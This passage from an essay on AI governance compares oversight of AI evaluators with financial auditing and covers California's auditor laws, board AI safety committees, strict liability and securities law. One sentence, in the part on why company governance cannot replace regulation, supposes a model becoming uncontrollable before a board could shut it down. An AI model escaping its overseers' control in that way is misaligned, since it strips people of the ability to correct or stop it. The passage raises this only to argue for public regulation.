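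Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's November assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose any removal and to say whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. A financial auditor also publishes a short opinion and almost none of its evidence. Investors accept that because the auditor applies a public standard and a separate board inspects its work. Anthropic concedes that no standard yet exists for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

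Two further rules protect the public when a company and its financial auditor disagree. When a listed company announces a change of auditor, the old auditor must state whether it agrees with what the company said about the change. An auditor that finds a serious illegal act must tell the board, and if the company neither deals with it nor tells the SEC, the auditor must report it to the SEC. AI evaluators would need equivalents of both rules. Otherwise, a developer could let the contract of an evaluator that criticized it lapse without anyone outside learning why.

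California has enacted two laws on AI auditing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent verification organizations. The other requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. Both laws govern who may do this work, which is useful only if developers have to hire someone to do it.

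### A safety committee on every board

An evaluator also needs somebody inside the company with the authority to act on a bad report. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee on its board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI while all three were private, and argue that the companies' unusual structures created new conflicts. An ordinary startup's structure is no safer, because venture investors usually take board seats, from which they can influence the budget and dismiss the chief executive. The committee would make safety part of the board's work without waiting for an IPO, and listing rules don't require such a committee in any case.

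*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) recommends something similar for companies that make money from AI. Strine was chief justice of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. He thinks boards leave too much to their audit committees, whose members are chosen to understand accounts. A separate committee could include people who understand the company's main product and the harm it might do. He recalls that Enron's directors apparently never asked how the company was protected against a fall in its share price. The protection came from entities funded with Enron's own shares, so it would fail if the share price fell.

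Strine wants more directors who know the industry. But according to Board Agenda, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in 2023 that the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts, and that boards need some distance from how developers think about risk. Both could be right, because a committee needs someone who can tell when a test result is misleading and someone who will ask why the company wants to release the model at all.

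A committee's powers matter at least as much as its members. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, while the committees in the White House accord receive reports and should make sure problems are fixed. A federal law requiring a stronger committee would be harder to avoid than a state law, because a company can move its legal home to another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.

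### Why company governance can't replace regulation

Strine and Tallarita both support better boards, but neither thinks better boards are enough. Tallarita wrote that governance innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He argued that if a model became uncontrollable, a cautious board would be too late to shut it down. The most he hoped for was that companies could make safety profitable.

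Strine reaches the same conclusion from history. Companies that sold tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and opioids greatly harmed other people. Strine argues that shareholders often collect their profits years before anyone adds up the damage, and rarely have to give the money back. He therefore calls it nonsense to say, as corporate lawyers often do, that shareholders are paid last, after everyone with a legitimate claim on the company. He compares business to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

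Strine would at first make companies strictly liable for harm caused by the AI they use. If a bank's AI system wrongly refused someone a loan, for instance, that person would not have to work out how the system failed or prove that the bank had been careless. Later, the law could allow a defence for companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgement alone. If the company responsible had too little money to pay, the victim could claim from its owners, so a developer couldn't avoid liability by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

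Strict liability would also give shareholders a reason to oppose a reckless release, because they would lose money if the developer had to pay for the harm it caused. A listed developer might then respond faster than a private one, because its share price could fall as soon as the risk became known. Strict liability works less well for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to sue.

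The best argument for relying on securities law in the meantime is that it already works, at least for investors. The SEC dates from 1934 and has thousands of staff. Judges have spent decades deciding what counts as a misleading statement, and investors with a good case can easily find a law firm to bring it. New York's AI office, by contrast, made its first full-time hire only this September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). California's registry of auditors may be two years away, and developers could release several more generations of models by then.

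Securities law is also harder to remove than state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge those state laws in court, and Congress could override them. Strine warns that technology companies spend heavily to influence such decisions. There is no comparable campaign against the basic ban on lying to investors.

But the SEC's experienced staff could only punish a developer for lying to shareholders about a dangerous model. They couldn't order it to make the model safer, and few of them are trained to judge whether it is dangerous. AI regulators need those powers and skills, and could copy the rest from securities law, including inspections of auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. US accounting firms largely policed themselves, as Trump now wants AI companies to do, until Congress created a board to inspect financial auditors in July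 2002, less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt.
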